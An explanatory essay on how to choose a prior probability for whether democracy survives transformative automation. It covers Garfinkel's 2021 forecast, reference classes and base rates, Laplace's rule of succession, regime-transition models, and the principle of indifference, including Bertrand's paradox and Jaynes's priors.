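# Fifty-Fifty or the Historical Record? Choosing a Prior for Whether Democracy Survives Transformative Technology

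## Two ways to start a forecast when the future may not resemble the past

Democracy has been common for about two hundred of the roughly five thousand years that states have existed. Many researchers expect machines to eventually do most of the work people are now paid to do, and some of them doubt that democracy would survive the change. Forecasters need a starting probability to estimate whether it would, and they disagree about where to get one.

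One forecaster starts from the historical record, crediting democracy with two hundred of the past five thousand years, or 4%. The count is crude, but it suggests that dictatorship is normal and the present spread of democracy is an exception. Garfinkel (2021), in *Is democracy a fad?*, reasoned partly in this way and judged a major decline of democracy more likely than not. Another forecaster replies that past regimes are poor evidence about full automation because no state has yet lived through it. On this view, a person with no reason to favour either outcome should start at 50%. The two forecasters can then read the same arguments about wages, armies and protest and still reach very different estimates if those arguments are too weak to close the gap.

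A technology is usually called "transformative" if it changes society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, a post he wrote while co-running the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, Karnofsky defines transformative AI more loosely, as AI powerful enough to bring "a new, qualitatively different future". He then narrows this to AI that can automate essentially all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology, which is easier to recognise.

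### Credence, prior and evidence

A credence is a degree of belief expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. Some theorists of probability would refuse to assign any number to the survival of democracy. Richard von Mises, who in 1928 defined probability as the frequency of an outcome in a long series of repeated events, asked whether there is a probability of Germany one day going to war with Liberia. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probability and Induction* explains that this question has no meaning on his definition, because there is no series of such events to count. Democracy's encounter with full automation is also a one-off event. If probability measures belief, however, we can meaningfully ask how strongly a person should expect democracy to survive, given what that person knows.

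An example in the same encyclopedia article shows what fifty-fifty can mean. A coin has either two heads or two tails, and the person about to toss it does not know which. The physical chance of heads is 0 or 1, but the person's credence should be 0.5 until they look at the coin, when it will change to 0 or 1. Similarly, a 50% credence that democracy will survive can mean that the forecaster cannot tell which outcome is more likely, even if the two are not equally likely.

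A prior is the credence a forecaster gives a hypothesis before considering the evidence about the particular case. To update by Bayes's theorem, the forecaster multiplies the prior for each hypothesis by the probability of the evidence if that hypothesis were true, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a factory whose three machines make 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 items a day, with fault rates of 4%, 2% and 4%. An inspector picks up a faulty item and wants to know which machine made it. The inspector's priors, based on the production figures, are 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. After updating on the fact that the item is faulty, the credences are 20%, 20% and 60%.

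Without the production figures, the inspector might fall back on the principle of indifference, which gives equal probability to possibilities one has no reason to rank. Each machine then starts at one third, and the same faulty item changes the probabilities to 40%, 20% and 40%. Statisticians call this starting point an uninformative prior, or an ignorance prior, because it favours no possibility. It has a well-known defect called partition dependence, which means that the equal shares change when someone divides the same possibilities differently. Nobody would defend equal shares if the production figures were available, but forecasters disagree about whether they have comparable data for democracy.

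### What the datasets count as a democracy

Counting regimes requires a definition, and the three datasets that political scientists use most do not share one. V-Dem, short for Varieties of Democracy, is a project at the University of Gothenburg that draws on more than 4,200 scholars and country experts and covers 202 countries and territories from 1789 to 2025. From its ratings Nord, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Democracy Report 2026*, sort countries into four regime types:

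- A closed autocracy holds no multiparty elections for the executive (35 countries at the end of 2025).
- An electoral autocracy holds them, but they are not free and fair enough, or freedom of expression and association falls short (57).
- An electoral democracy has free and fair multiparty elections, with satisfactory suffrage and freedoms (56).
- A liberal democracy adds courts and a legislature that constrain the executive, civil liberties, and equality before the law (31).

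That makes 87 democracies and 92 autocracies, but 13 of the democracies and eight of the autocracies are so close to the dividing line that measurement error could have put them on the wrong side. Nord and colleagues therefore give a range of 74 to 95 democracies around their best estimate. They use "democratic breakdown" only for a decline that turns a democracy into an autocracy. The United States' rating fell from liberal to electoral democracy in 2025, which by this definition is a steep decline but not a breakdown. A forecast of "the end of American democracy" can therefore come out true or false depending on whether its author meant a steep decline or a breakdown.

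Polity, an older American dataset, scores states from −10 to +10 on how rulers gain office, what constrains them and how open political competition is. Researchers conventionally treat scores of +6 and above as democracy and scores from −5 to +5 as a mixed type called "anocracy". Polity does not measure how many adults can vote, so the United States counts as a democracy for most of the nineteenth century. Freedom House, a Washington organisation, gives countries up to 100 points for political rights and civil liberties and labels them Free, Partly Free or Not Free. It also keeps a separate list of electoral democracies, which has a lower threshold than the Free label.

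### Reference classes, base rates and hazards

A forecaster working from the historical record picks a reference class, the set of past cases to which a new case is compared, and uses the base rate, which is how often the outcome occurred in that set. Psychologists call this the outside view. A forecaster taking the inside view reasons from the details of the case, including its causes, its mechanisms and what is new about it. Karnofsky illustrates the outside view with a founder who says that her start-up will be the next Google. Only a tiny fraction of start-ups become anything like Google, so the starting probability is very low, and the founder has to explain what sets her company apart.

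Choosing a reference class is harder than the start-up example suggests. Hájek's *The reference class problem is your problem too* explains that the same event can be classified in various ways, and its probability may change with the classification. In V-Dem's figures for 2025, 49% of countries are democracies, 26% of the world's people live in one, and every country in Western Europe and North America is a democracy. Someone asking whether a country will be democratic at some later date could start from any of these figures, even though they all come from the same data for the same year.

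The difficulty grows when the forecast concerns survival over time. Such a forecast depends on the hazard, the probability that something still standing fails in the next year. The number of liberal democracies fell from 45 in 2009 to 31 in 2025, a net loss of about 2.3% a year. The total for liberal and electoral democracies fell only from 91 to 87 over the same period, or about 0.3% a year. Measured from 2016, when that total peaked at 95, the net loss is about 1% a year. The true hazard is higher than these net figures wherever new democracies replaced lost ones. If a forecaster nevertheless used them as hazards and held them constant for a century, 74% of today's democracies would survive at the lowest rate, 37% at the middle one and 10% at the highest.

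Hans Reichenbach, the philosopher who named the reference class problem, advised using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. This works for life insurance, but it soon stops helping with democracy, because each narrowing leaves fewer cases, and the class that fits best, democracies in fully automated economies, has no members. Pleading ignorance instead of choosing a class doesn't avoid the reference class problem either, if Hájek is right that a version of it arises for accounts that define probability by equally possible cases, by logical relations or by personal belief.

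Another worry is that the historical record may not be steady enough to use. The Victorian logician John Venn distinguished series whose frequencies stabilize as cases accumulate from series whose apparent regularity eventually disappears, and he allowed talk of probability only for the first kind, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Economists call a change in the process that generated past data a structural break, and old frequencies may mislead after one. People who expect automation to transform politics are predicting such a break. They could be right, and a forecaster who relies on the record is assuming that they are wrong or that the break will be small.

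### The rule of succession

A formula from the eighteenth century connects the two starting points. Pierre-Simon Laplace wanted the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow, for a person who knows only that it has risen every day so far. His rule of succession covers any event that has occurred s times in n trials. The chance that it occurs on the next trial is

(s + 1) / (n + 2).

The derivation starts with a forecaster who knows nothing about the event's long-run frequency, p, and so treats every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely. This is a uniform prior. We can represent it by throwing a red ball at random onto a line one metre long and letting p be its distance in metres from the left end. We then throw n white balls in the same way. Each has probability p of landing to the left of the red ball, so a white ball on the left can represent an occurrence of the event. The forecaster learns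 that s white balls landed on the left, but not where the red ball is.

The n + 1 balls divide the line into n + 2 gaps. Since every ball fell in the same random way, the next white ball is equally likely to land in any gap. If s white balls lie to the left of the red one, s + 1 gaps are on that side, so the next ball lands on the left with probability (s + 1)/(n + 2).

Calculus gives the same result. If the frequency is p, a particular sequence with s occurrences in n trials has probability p^s(1 − p)^(n−s). Under a uniform prior, Bayes's theorem makes the updated credence in each p proportional to that expression. The chance of an occurrence on the next trial is the average of p weighted by those credences, which is the integral of p^(s+1)(1 − p)^(n−s) from 0 to 1 divided by the integral of p^s(1 − p)^(n−s) over the same range. The ratio simplifies to (s + 1)/(n + 2).

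With no trials, the rule of succession gives a probability of 1/2, the same as a fifty-fifty prior. After five thousand years of sunrises, it gives odds of about 1.8 million to one on another. Laplace added that the odds are far better for a person who understands what makes the sun rise, which conceded a good deal to the inside view.

The general form is (s + a)/(n + a + b), where s is the number of occurrences in n real trials, and a and b are the numbers of imaginary occurrences and non-occurrences the forecaster adds. The prior credence is a/(a + b), and its weight is a + b, the number of real trials needed to count as much as the prior. Laplace's rule sets a and b to 1. Setting both to 0 leaves the raw frequency, which produces certainty whenever an event has always or never happened.

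Suppose two forecasters watch an event that occurs in a third of trials. One starts with an estimate of 50% and gives it as much weight as two observed trials. The other has studied what look like similar events, so she starts at 5% and gives that estimate as much weight as twenty trials.

| Occurrences so far | Start at 50% (a = 1, b = 1) | Start at 5% (a = 1, b = 19) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 0 | 50% | 5% |
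| 1 of 3 | 40% | 9% |
| 10 of 30 | 34% | 22% |
| 1,000 of 3,000 | 33% | 33% |

The prior almost entirely determines the forecast after three trials but hardly matters after three thousand. Democracy's place in this table depends on what counts as a trial. There are thousands of trials if each year of each democratic government counts as one, but only one or two if a trial is a technological upheaval on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. The larger count also overstates the strength of the evidence, because the formula assumes that trials are independent given p, and the outcomes for Denmark in 1995 and 1996 are hardly independent.

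### Scoring a forecast

A forecaster is well calibrated if the events she puts at 70% happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for her other probabilities. She is overconfident if her probabilities are closer to 0 or 1 than her record or evidence supports. The log score penalizes each forecast by minus the natural logarithm of the probability she gave to what actually happened, so lower scores are better. On average, she scores best by stating the probability she actually believes.

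A fifty-fifty forecast receives a penalty of 0.69 whether or not the event occurs. A 90% forecast receives 0.11 if the event occurs and 2.30 if it does not, and a 99% forecast receives 0.01 or 4.61. A forecaster who always says 90% therefore does better than one who always says 50% only if she is right more than about 73% of the time. One who always says 99% must be right more than about 85% of the time. Assigning zero probability to something that then happens carries an infinite penalty, which is a practical reason not to use the raw frequency when the record contains no occurrences.

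A cautious forecast of fifty-fifty can also score badly. If an event happens in 5% of cases, a forecaster who says 5% each time has an average log loss of about 0.20, while one who always says 50% has a loss of 0.69. The dispute about democracy is over whether the 5% is real, and one outcome will not settle it. A person who gives democracy an 80% chance of surviving and sees it fall may still have been well calibrated, and only her forecasts on many other questions could show whether she was.

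## Garfinkel's forecast that democracy will recede within a thousand years

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on the governance of AI, published his essay on a personal blog in February 2021. He admitted that he had not read much about democracy and that experts might easily find mistakes. He bases his case mainly on the long record of dictatorship.

Garfinkel was asking about "proper democracy", in which elections at least indirectly choose the most important figures in the state, a large part of the population can vote, and officials count the votes more or less accurately and equally. Some small Greek states came close for a couple of centuries. Elsewhere, states with democratic elements tended to lose them as they expanded or fell under the influence of larger neighbours. Garfinkel thought no sensible person a thousand years ago would have predicted democracy's recent surge.

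Democracy's two hundred years of growth did not reassure Garfinkel, because other social trends, such as Greek democracy and European witch-hunting, lasted about that long and then reversed. Witch-hunting took off early in the sixteenth century and killed tens or perhaps hundreds of thousands of people before it all but vanished in the early eighteenth. Other trends have lasted far longer. Egyptians mummified their dead for about three thousand years, Christianity and Islam have each survived for well over a thousand, and the state shows no sign of disappearing.

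### The forecast and its conditions

Garfinkel begins the essay by asking how surprised we should be if, a thousand years from now, democracy is no more common than it was in the year 1000. In a footnote, he gives a 4-in-5 chance to a milder outcome, that the share of people living in proper democracies will be "substantially lower" than it is today. He puts today's share at between 10% and 50%, depending on what counts as a proper democracy. A fall from 50% to 25% would presumably qualify as substantially lower, even though democracy would still be far more common than it was in the year 1000.

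The forecast applies only if individual people still at least sort of exist in a thousand years, number at least a million and largely govern themselves. It leaves out extinction and any future in which AI systems are in charge, so it does not estimate the chance that democracy will exist in 3021. When Michael Aird, a researcher who kept a database of forecasts about humanity's long-term future, asked in the essay's comments which futures Garfinkel had in mind, Garfinkel described two. In one, AI has transformed the world but people still make some of the important political decisions. In the other, AI has not yet transformed the world and people have not gone extinct. He had not worked out how likely each future was, or how likely democracy was to decline in each, and he warned against treating the 4-in-5 figure as rigorously thought through. He also added a note to the essay lowering the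 figure to 65%, which he called "mostly made-up".

The footnote gives enough reasoning to roughly reconstruct these numbers. If the spread of democracy is mostly a cultural phenomenon, Garfinkel expected democracy to peak and then fall back towards its historical level at some point in the next thousand years. If economic conditions caused the spread, he thought future economic changes were, at best, as likely to help democracy as to harm it. Suppose the chance of a substantial decline is 95% in the cultural case, a figure he did not give, and 50% in the economic case. A forecast of 80% then requires a credence of two thirds in the cultural explanation, and a forecast of 65% requires one third. The historical base rate matters a great deal in the cultural case and hardly at all in the economic one, so how far to trust it depends on why democracy spread.

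Garfinkel was more optimistic about the next few decades. He gave about a 70% chance that the average country's Polity score would be higher in 2050 than in 2021, if the Polity project still existed. He thought writers on democracy overreact to recent events, moving from near-religious faith in its progress to grave doubt in the age of fascism, then to optimism after the Cold War and back to worry. But Nord and colleagues count 44 countries becoming more autocratic in 2025 and 18 becoming more democratic, compared with 12 and 27 in 2005. That is a reason to lower the forecast for 2050, but twenty years of decline are only weak evidence about the next thousand years.

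### How long two-century trends last

Aird's main objection was that the essay drew on two reference classes but had examined only one. The first is past societies, where the base rate is the proportion that were proper democracies. The second is social trends that had already lasted a couple of centuries, where the base rate is the proportion that then continued. Aird agreed that democracy had been rare. But Garfinkel had said only that trends "often" reverse, which could be true if 5% of a very large number had done so. Aird could think of several trends that had lasted to the present day, and he wanted the forecast to stay closer to 50% until somebody had counted how many reversed.

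The essay's own examples support him. Of the six, Greek democracy and witch-hunting ended within a few centuries. The other four (mummification, Christianity, Islam and the state) lasted at least another thousand years after their first two hundred, which is as long as Garfinkel's forecast runs. He chose the examples to show that trends can go either way, so they are not a fair sample, but they don't support a reversal rate of 80%.

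In the absence of a count, the rule of succession gives a rough answer. After n successes in n trials, the chance of another success is (n + 1)/(n + 2), the chance of one more after that is (n + 2)/(n + 3), and so on. When we multiply these fractions together for the next m trials, nearly everything cancels, and the chance of surviving all of them is

(n + 1) / (n + m + 1).

If each year is a trial, a trend that has lasted 200 years has a chance of 201/1,201, or 17%, of lasting another thousand. That leaves an 83% chance of reversal, close to Garfinkel's original figure. If each century is a trial, the chance of survival is 3/13, or 23%. But the formula uses no information about democracy except its age, and it counts any interruption as the end, even though democracy could collapse and recover several times before 3021.

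Garfinkel also wondered whether surviving two modern centuries is more impressive than surviving two ancient ones, since economic and technological change is now much faster. He thought this might cancel out, because the coming centuries will probably be just as eventful. If a modern century contains five times as much change as an ancient one, both n and m in the formula grow fivefold, so the chance of survival stays at about 17%. If change speeds up further, m grows while n does not, and the chance falls.

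Aird proposed a dataset of social, moral, economic and political trends, sorted by how relevant they are to one another, so that forecasters could calculate how often each kind persists. He guessed that one person could make a useful first attempt in about a week. A reply to his comment suggested starting with a few well-documented times and places and listing the trends that historians consider notable. For the late Roman Empire, the list would include the rise of Christianity and also the cult of the sun god Sol Invictus, which was much less durable. Historians probably overlook many short-lived trends, especially in older periods, so such a list would tend to exaggerate how often trends persist.

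No count of this kind seems to have appeared since. Seshat, a databank on the characteristics of past societies associated with the researcher Peter Turchin, could supply some of the data, but somebody would still have to decide what counts as a trend and when each one began and ended. Economists who study historical persistence ask whether events from centuries ago still affect people today. They usually choose events whose effects they suspect have lasted, so we cannot use their findings to estimate what proportion of trends die out.

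### What to count

The other reference class, past societies, does have a base rate, but it depends heavily on the unit counted. The 4% figure comes from counting calendar years and treats all of the last two centuries as democratic. Fleck and Hanssen (2024), in *The Emergence of Democratic Constitutions*, show that democracies made up less than 5% of states at the start of that period and only about half at the end. If they averaged a quarter of states, and the number of states had been constant for five thousand years, the base rate would be 1% of state-years.

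Counting person-years raises the base rate, because so many of the people who have ever lived under a state lived recently. By common estimates of past world population, roughly 40% of all person-years since 3000 BC fall in the last two centuries. If a quarter of those were lived in a democracy, the base rate is about 10%.

| Unit | Approximate base rate of democracy |
|---|---|
| State-years since 3000 BC | 1% |
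| Calendar years since 3000 BC | 4% |
| Person-years since 3000 BC | 10% |
| People at the end of 2025 | 26% |
| Countries at the end of 2025 | 49% |

The choice of weighting affects recent trends as well as levels. According to Nord and colleagues, half of the world's people lived in democracies in 2005, so the share has almost halved in twenty years, while the number of democratic countries has barely fallen. They rate each country from 0 to 1 on an index of liberal democracy. The average across countries has dropped by 10% from its peak in 2012. Weighted by population, the average has dropped by 30% from its peak in 2003, and weighted by economic output, by 36% from its peak in 2000. They prefer to weight by population because they argue that democracy means rule by the people and that progress in the Seychelles does not make up for decline in India.

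Garfinkel's forecast is also about the share of people who live in democracies, so it is sensitive to how a few very large countries are classified. India has more than a sixth of the world's population, and Nord and colleagues class it as an electoral autocracy. If they classed it as a democracy, the share of people in democracies would rise from 26% to well over 40%. On their measure, a forecast made in 2005 that this share would become substantially lower would already have come true.

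A looser definition of democracy makes the historical record look less bleak. The political scientist David Stasavage distinguishes modern democracy, which is roughly what Garfinkel means by proper democracy, from "early democracy", in which rulers faced real constraints and some of the public took part in government, often through discussion rather than elections. *The distribution of power and inclusiveness across deep time*, by Feinman, Stasavage and colleagues, uses archaeological and written evidence to assess 40 cases from 31 past societies. Durham University's summary of the study, *Ancient societies reveal surprising global history of democracy* (2026), reports that shared and inclusive government was far more widespread than scholars once believed. The Field Museum's *New study shows democracy has deep global roots* (2026) contrasts the Mexican city of Teotihuacan, where people had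 more say, with the more autocratic Maya city of Copán.

This research should not change Garfinkel's forecast much. He had already noted that early democracies were not extremely rare, especially where states were small and weak, and few if any of them would meet his definition of democracy. The research matters more for forecasting whether ordinary people will keep some form of check on their rulers.

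One commenter went back even further in history. Many anthropologists have held that people lived for most of their history in small bands that made decisions by consensus and resisted anyone who tried to dominate, in which case autocracy is the recent exception. Others dispute this, citing evidence that many foraging societies were large, settled and unequal. Garfinkel could reply that only states belong in the reference class, but the commenter pointed out that someone else could then include only industrialized states, where democracy has done much better. Both restrictions depend on a view about which causes matter, and that view cannot be derived from the base rate.

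### Selection among societies

Another commenter doubted that we should expect any return to the historical average. The commenter argued that societies compete, and that those with better ways of governing themselves grow while the rest copy them or disappear. Large modern societies have to process a great deal of information to make good decisions, and democracy may do this better than top-down rule. If so, its rarity among small agrarian kingdoms is weak evidence about its prospects now. The commenter did not conclude that democracy would last, because selection is much messier among societies than among organisms, and conditions are changing so quickly that today's advantage could disappear.

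Selection works most obviously through war. A third commenter argued that medieval republics in northern Italy and Germany mostly fell to neighbours that could raise large peasant armies, but that democracies have won most of the major wars since the Dutch revolt against Spain. Democracies could borrow more credibly, for example, and rarely needed to purge their officers to prevent coups. Fleck and Hanssen cite research on how autocrats may strengthen their own position but weaken the state when they block the flow of information and appoint loyal but incompetent officials. They also suggest that frequent war helped democracy spread in ancient Greece, because an elite facing defeat had a strong incentive to try better institutions.

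But selection worked against popular government for most of recorded history. In *The Decline and Rise of Democracy*, Stasavage argues that many early democracies disappeared because societies grew, rulers found new ways to monitor production, and people had difficulty moving elsewhere. The selection argument is a good reason not to expect democracy to drift back to 1% or 4% simply because that was normal. Whether democracy survives still depends on which governments future conditions favour, and Garfinkel feared that automation would favour dictatorships.

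### A model with two transition rates

We can make the idea of a historical average more precise by looking at how often countries change regime. Let d be the probability that a democracy breaks down in a given year, and a the probability that a non-democracy becomes a democracy. If a share x of countries are democracies this year, the expected share next year is

x(1 − d) + (1 − x)a.

The share stops changing when the countries leaving democracy balance those joining it, so that xd = (1 − x)a. Solving for x gives the long-run share:

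x = a / (a + d).

If 2% of democracies break down each year and 1% of other countries democratize, the share of countries that are democracies settles at one third, even though individual countries keep changing regime. The starting share makes no difference in the long run, because the gap between the current share and the long-run share shrinks by a fraction a + d, here 3%, every year. The gap halves in about 23 years and is almost zero after a thousand.

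*Quantifying the 'end of history' through a Bayesian Markov-chain approach* (2022) describes a similar model with mixed regimes as a third category. Both versions assume that a country's chance of changing regime depends only on its current regime (the Markov property). Under this assumption, a democracy founded last year is as secure as one founded two centuries ago.

We can estimate the rates from Fleck and Hanssen's data. They tracked regime changes over successive twenty-year intervals, using Polity scores for modern states from 1800 to 2015 and a catalogue of Greek city-states for 540 to 320 BC. The formula works for twenty-year rates too, provided a and d cover the same length of time. In the last column below, we apply it to their counts, leaving out states that entered or left the data.

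| Period | Democracies that broke down | Non-democracies that democratized | Implied long-run share of democracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greece, 540–320 BC | 46 of 117 (39%) | 68 of 293 (23%) | 37% |
| Modern states, 1800–2015 | 65 of 263 (25%) | 106 of 887 (12%) | 33% |
| From 1920–39 to 1940–59 only | 11 of 26 (42%) | 2 of 84 (2%) | 5% |
| From 1980–99 to 2000–15 only | 20 of 94 (21%) | 50 of 204 (25%) | 54% |

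These rates are rough. Fleck and Hanssen counted every regime change within an interval but counted stability only from one interval to the next, which makes regime change look more frequent than it was. The Greek data cover 176 of more than a thousand known city-states, and nearly half of those 176 appear in only one interval.

Fleck and Hanssen themselves conclude that non-democracies were more likely to become democracies than the reverse, and that most states would eventually be democratic if this continued. Over the whole modern period, there were more changes to democracy than away from it, 106 against 65, but only because there were far more non-democracies. Each was about half as likely to become a democracy as a democracy was to break down. Non-democracies had the higher rate of change in only three of the ten modern comparisons between one interval and the next. One of the three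 was the most recent, which included the end of the Cold War.

A forecaster who expects the next thousand years to resemble the last two centuries as a whole should therefore expect democracies to fall from 49% of countries to about a third. Rates from around the end of the Cold War would instead imply no decline, and mid-twentieth-century rates would imply that democracy almost disappears. If about 180 countries change independently, chance alone would seldom move the share more than seven percentage points from its long-run level. Nearly all the uncertainty is about the rates a and d, so a 4-in-5 forecast of decline is mostly a judgement about what they will be.

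Nobody has counted regime changes for most of the pre-modern world, but we can use the formula to estimate their rates from the share of states that were democracies. If that share was 1% in the long run, breakdown must have been 99 times as likely as democratization. If pre-modern democracies also broke down as often as Greek ones did, at 39% every twenty years, then only about 0.4% of other states democratized in the same time, compared with 12% in the modern period. The breakdown rate has changed by a much smaller factor, falling from 39% to 25%. On these assumptions, democracy used to be rare mainly because dictatorships hardly ever democratized. A return to the historical norm would require democratization to become that rare again. Garfinkel's argument about automation predicts this change, since elites with little to fear from the public would have little reason to share power.

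Democracy might be harder to dislodge once it is established. One commenter on the essay, citing research on democratic breakdown, noted that consolidated democracies seem fairly resistant to coups because norms, parties and armies have adapted to democracy. If so, d falls as democracies age, and the Markov assumption makes the model too pessimistic. Garfinkel doubted that this resistance would last for centuries if the conditions that first produced democracy were gone.

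The assumption that countries change independently errs in the other direction, because it rules out many democracies collapsing together. Athens and Sparta each spread its own form of government to other cities, and Fleck and Hanssen think that American and Soviet influence had a similar effect in the twentieth century. The Greek transition rates imply that democracy's share of the recorded city-states would settle at 37%, but it had reached about half three times by 338 BC, when Philip of Macedon defeated Athens and its allies. By the time his son Alexander died fifteen years later, no independent city-states remained, and their democracies could no longer govern themselves.

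## The proposal to start from fifty-fifty instead

In the comments on Garfinkel's essay, Aird raised the idea of starting at 50% because there was no count of long-lasting trends. Garfinkel also considered fifty-fifty there, for one unusual future in which whole brain emulations (software copies of individual human minds) have largely replaced biological people. Neither proposed it as the answer to the whole question.

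Aird's reason for starting at 50% would no longer apply once someone counted how often comparable trends had reversed. Suppose a forecaster starts at 50% and applies Laplace's rule. If 24 of 30 comparable trends had reversed, the estimated chance of reversal would be 25/32, or 78%, close to the 4-in-5 that Aird was questioning. If 10 of the 30 had reversed, it would be 11/32, or 34%. In both cases, starting at 50% moves the estimate less than two percentage points from the observed frequency.

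Garfinkel's reason for starting at 50% would still hold after that research. Aird had asked whether the forecast covered emulations, and Garfinkel replied that he had gone back and forth. He still thought that automation would favour dictatorship if other AI systems did most of the work, and that the historical record was relevant. But anyone who can copy emulations can create more voters before an election, and he felt "a bit silly" offering detailed arguments about such a foreign world. He therefore saw a "somewhat stronger case" for starting at 50%. Studying more Roman cults or medieval republics would not make that world more familiar. A theory of how copyable people would govern themselves might help, but it would be an inside-view argument rather than a base rate.

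Garfinkel remarked that if people changed beyond recognition, it would be hard to understand what "democracy" meant. Answering 50% does not resolve this, because someone would first have to decide what counts as democracy surviving, for example whether a parliament elected by a million copies of one person is democratic.

### Dividing the same possibilities differently

People often say "50%" when they mean that they have no idea. Using fifty-fifty to represent ignorance is subject to partition dependence, which means that the probability of an outcome depends on how we divide the possibilities. John Maynard Keynes, who named the principle of indifference in 1921, gave an example that Norton (2008) retells in *Ignorance and Indifference*. A man comes from France, Ireland or Great Britain, and we do not know which. If we give each place an equal probability, France gets 1/3. If we combine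 Ireland and Great Britain into "the British Isles", France gets 1/2, although we have learned nothing about the man.

The probability assigned to democracy also depends on how the possibilities are divided. If they are "democratic" and "not democratic", democracy gets 1/2. If they are democracy, dictatorship and rule by something that is neither, it gets 1/3. But Garfinkel asked about the share of people who live in democracies, and a uniform prior on that share gives a 26% chance that it will fall below today's 26%. If "substantially lower" means less than half of today's share, the chance is 13%, far below 4 in 5. The same prior would have given a 50% chance of decline in 2005, when half the world's people lived in democracies.

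The spread is wider still for the question of whether a particular democracy will survive another hundred years. If the yearly hazard is a constant h, the chance of survival is (1 − h)^100. A forecaster who treats every hazard between 0 and 1 as equally likely should average this over the whole range:

∫ (1 − h)^100 dh from 0 to 1 = 1/101, or about 1%.

The result is so low because half of the prior probability is on annual failure rates above 50%, and hardly any democracy would last a decade at such rates. If the forecaster instead treats every chance of failure per decade as equally likely, the probability of surviving ten decades is 1/11, or 9%. Treating every chance of failure per century as equally likely gives 50% again.

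A log-uniform prior gives equal probability to every tenfold range of hazards, and there are four such ranges between 0.00001 and 0.1. The average chance of surviving a century is 99.6% for hazards between 0.00001 and 0.0001, 96% between 0.0001 and 0.001, 70% between 0.001 and 0.01, and 9% between 0.01 and 0.1. The mean of the four is 69%. This figure depends on the limits. Raising the lower limit to 0.001 would give 39%, and reducing it to 0.0000001 would give 79%.

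Each of these priors could be taken to express ignorance, yet they give probabilities ranging from 1% to 69%. The last column of the table updates each prior on a single fact from the historical record, that the democracy has already lasted two hundred years. This brings the probabilities much closer together.

| Prior | Chance of surviving a century, no record used | Chance after 200 years of survival |
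|---|---|---|
| Uniform on the chance of failure per century | 50% | 75% |
| Uniform on the chance of failure per decade | 9% | 68% |
| Uniform on the chance of failure per year | 1% | 67% |
| Log-uniform on yearly hazards from 0.00001 to 0.1 | 69% | 93% |

The choice of an ignorance prior therefore matters most to a forecaster who doesn't use the historical record at all. Someone who expects automation to change the hazard completely has a reason not to use it, but their answer will then depend almost entirely on the unit of time they choose.

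Starting from fifty-fifty also requires an assumption about the hazard. If the hazard is constant, a 50% chance of surviving a century implies a hazard of about 0.7% a year, a 93% chance of surviving ten years and a 0.1% chance of surviving a thousand. Answering 50% for every period also requires an assumption, because if the chances of lasting fifty years and a hundred years are both 50%, a democracy that lasts the first fifty years is certain to last the next fifty.

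### Bertrand's paradox

One might blame these conflicts on the vagueness of political categories, but they occur in geometry too. In the late 1880s the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand asked his readers to imagine an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on a circle, and a chord drawn across the circle at random. What is the probability that the chord is longer than a side of the triangle? Shackel, in *Bertrand’s Paradox and the Principle of Indifference*, sets out the three standard answers:

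- Fix one end of the chord at a corner of the triangle and treat every direction as equally likely. The chord is longer if it passes through the triangle, which happens for a third of the directions, so the probability is 1/3.
- Fix the direction of the chord and treat every distance from the centre as equally likely. The chord is longer if it passes within half a radius of the centre, so the probability is 1/2.
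- Treat every position of the chord's midpoint as equally likely. The midpoint must fall in an inner circle with half the radius, and therefore a quarter of the area, so the probability is 1/4.

Bertrand concluded that the question was badly posed. Marinoff (1994), in *A Resolution of Bertrand's Paradox*, agrees that it is vague but argues that each version has its own consistent answer once we say how the chord is chosen. Shackel objects, following the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, that the principle of indifference was supposed to supply that missing information. If we must be told which quantity to treat as uniform, the principle adds nothing. Marinoff's solution would help even less with democracy, because nobody can specify a procedure by which the hazard is chosen.

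The physicist Edwin Jaynes thought the question did have a unique answer. In *The Well-Posed Problem* (1973), he imagines tossing long straws onto a circle drawn on the floor. The question does not specify the direction the observer is facing, the size of the circle or its exact position. Jaynes argued that if the question has a definite answer, changing any of these must not affect it.

Because direction doesn't matter, the probability can depend only on the distance r from the centre to the chord's midpoint. Because size doesn't matter, a smaller circle inside the original must give the same answer. That leaves densities per unit area proportional to r^(q − 2), where q is a positive constant, and the chance of a long chord is then (1/2)^q. The answer 1/4 corresponds to q = 2 and the answer 1/2 to q = 1, while no value of q produces the distribution behind the answer 1/3. Because position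 doesn't matter, moving the circle slightly must change nothing, and only q = 1 allows this. Jaynes and a colleague then tossed broom straws onto a five-inch circle, and the chord lengths from 128 successful tosses closely matched his prediction.

The experiment confirms that 1/2 is right for carelessly tossed straws, but it is less clear whether 1/2 is right for chords in general. Shackel argues that Jaynes solved a narrower problem, about straight lines that fall across a whole plane and can cut many circles at once, whereas Bertrand asked only about chords of a circle. R-bloggers' *failures and uses of Jaynes' principle of transformation groups* (2015) reports a more direct challenge from Alon Drory, who claims to derive all three of Bertrand's answers from the same symmetries Jaynes used. In *Defusing Bertrand's paradox* (2015), Gyenis and Rédei interpret the paradox as proof that relabelling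 a set of events need not preserve equal probabilities.

Giving the candidate answers equal weight and averaging them doesn't avoid the choice between them. Shackel calls this meta-indifference and finds that the paradox returns, because there are infinitely many ways to assign probabilities to chords and no natural way to weight them equally. The average of the priors in the table above also depends on which ones we include. Averaging the four estimates that ignore the record gives democracy a 32% chance of surviving the century, but adding a fifth prior, uniform on the monthly chance of failure, lowers the average to about a quarter.

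### Priors that ignore the unit of time

Jaynes's approach is useful for hazards. *Prior Probabilities* (Jaynes, 1968) considers two observers who want to estimate the rate of an event but whose watches run at different speeds, so that a rate of λ on one watch is a rate of qλ on the other. If both observers are completely ignorant of the rate, they should use the same prior density f. Because they are also observing the same events, f(λ) must equal q·f(qλ) for every value of q. Only a density proportional to 1/λ satisfies this.

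That density is the log-uniform prior. The statistician Harold Jeffreys had already recommended it for positive quantities because it keeps its form when we raise a quantity to a power. The prior is log-uniform whether a forecaster thinks about the yearly hazard or its reciprocal, the expected lifetime in years. Switching from years to decades no longer matters either. So if we have to express ignorance about a hazard with a single prior, there is a better argument for something like 69% than for 1% or 50%.

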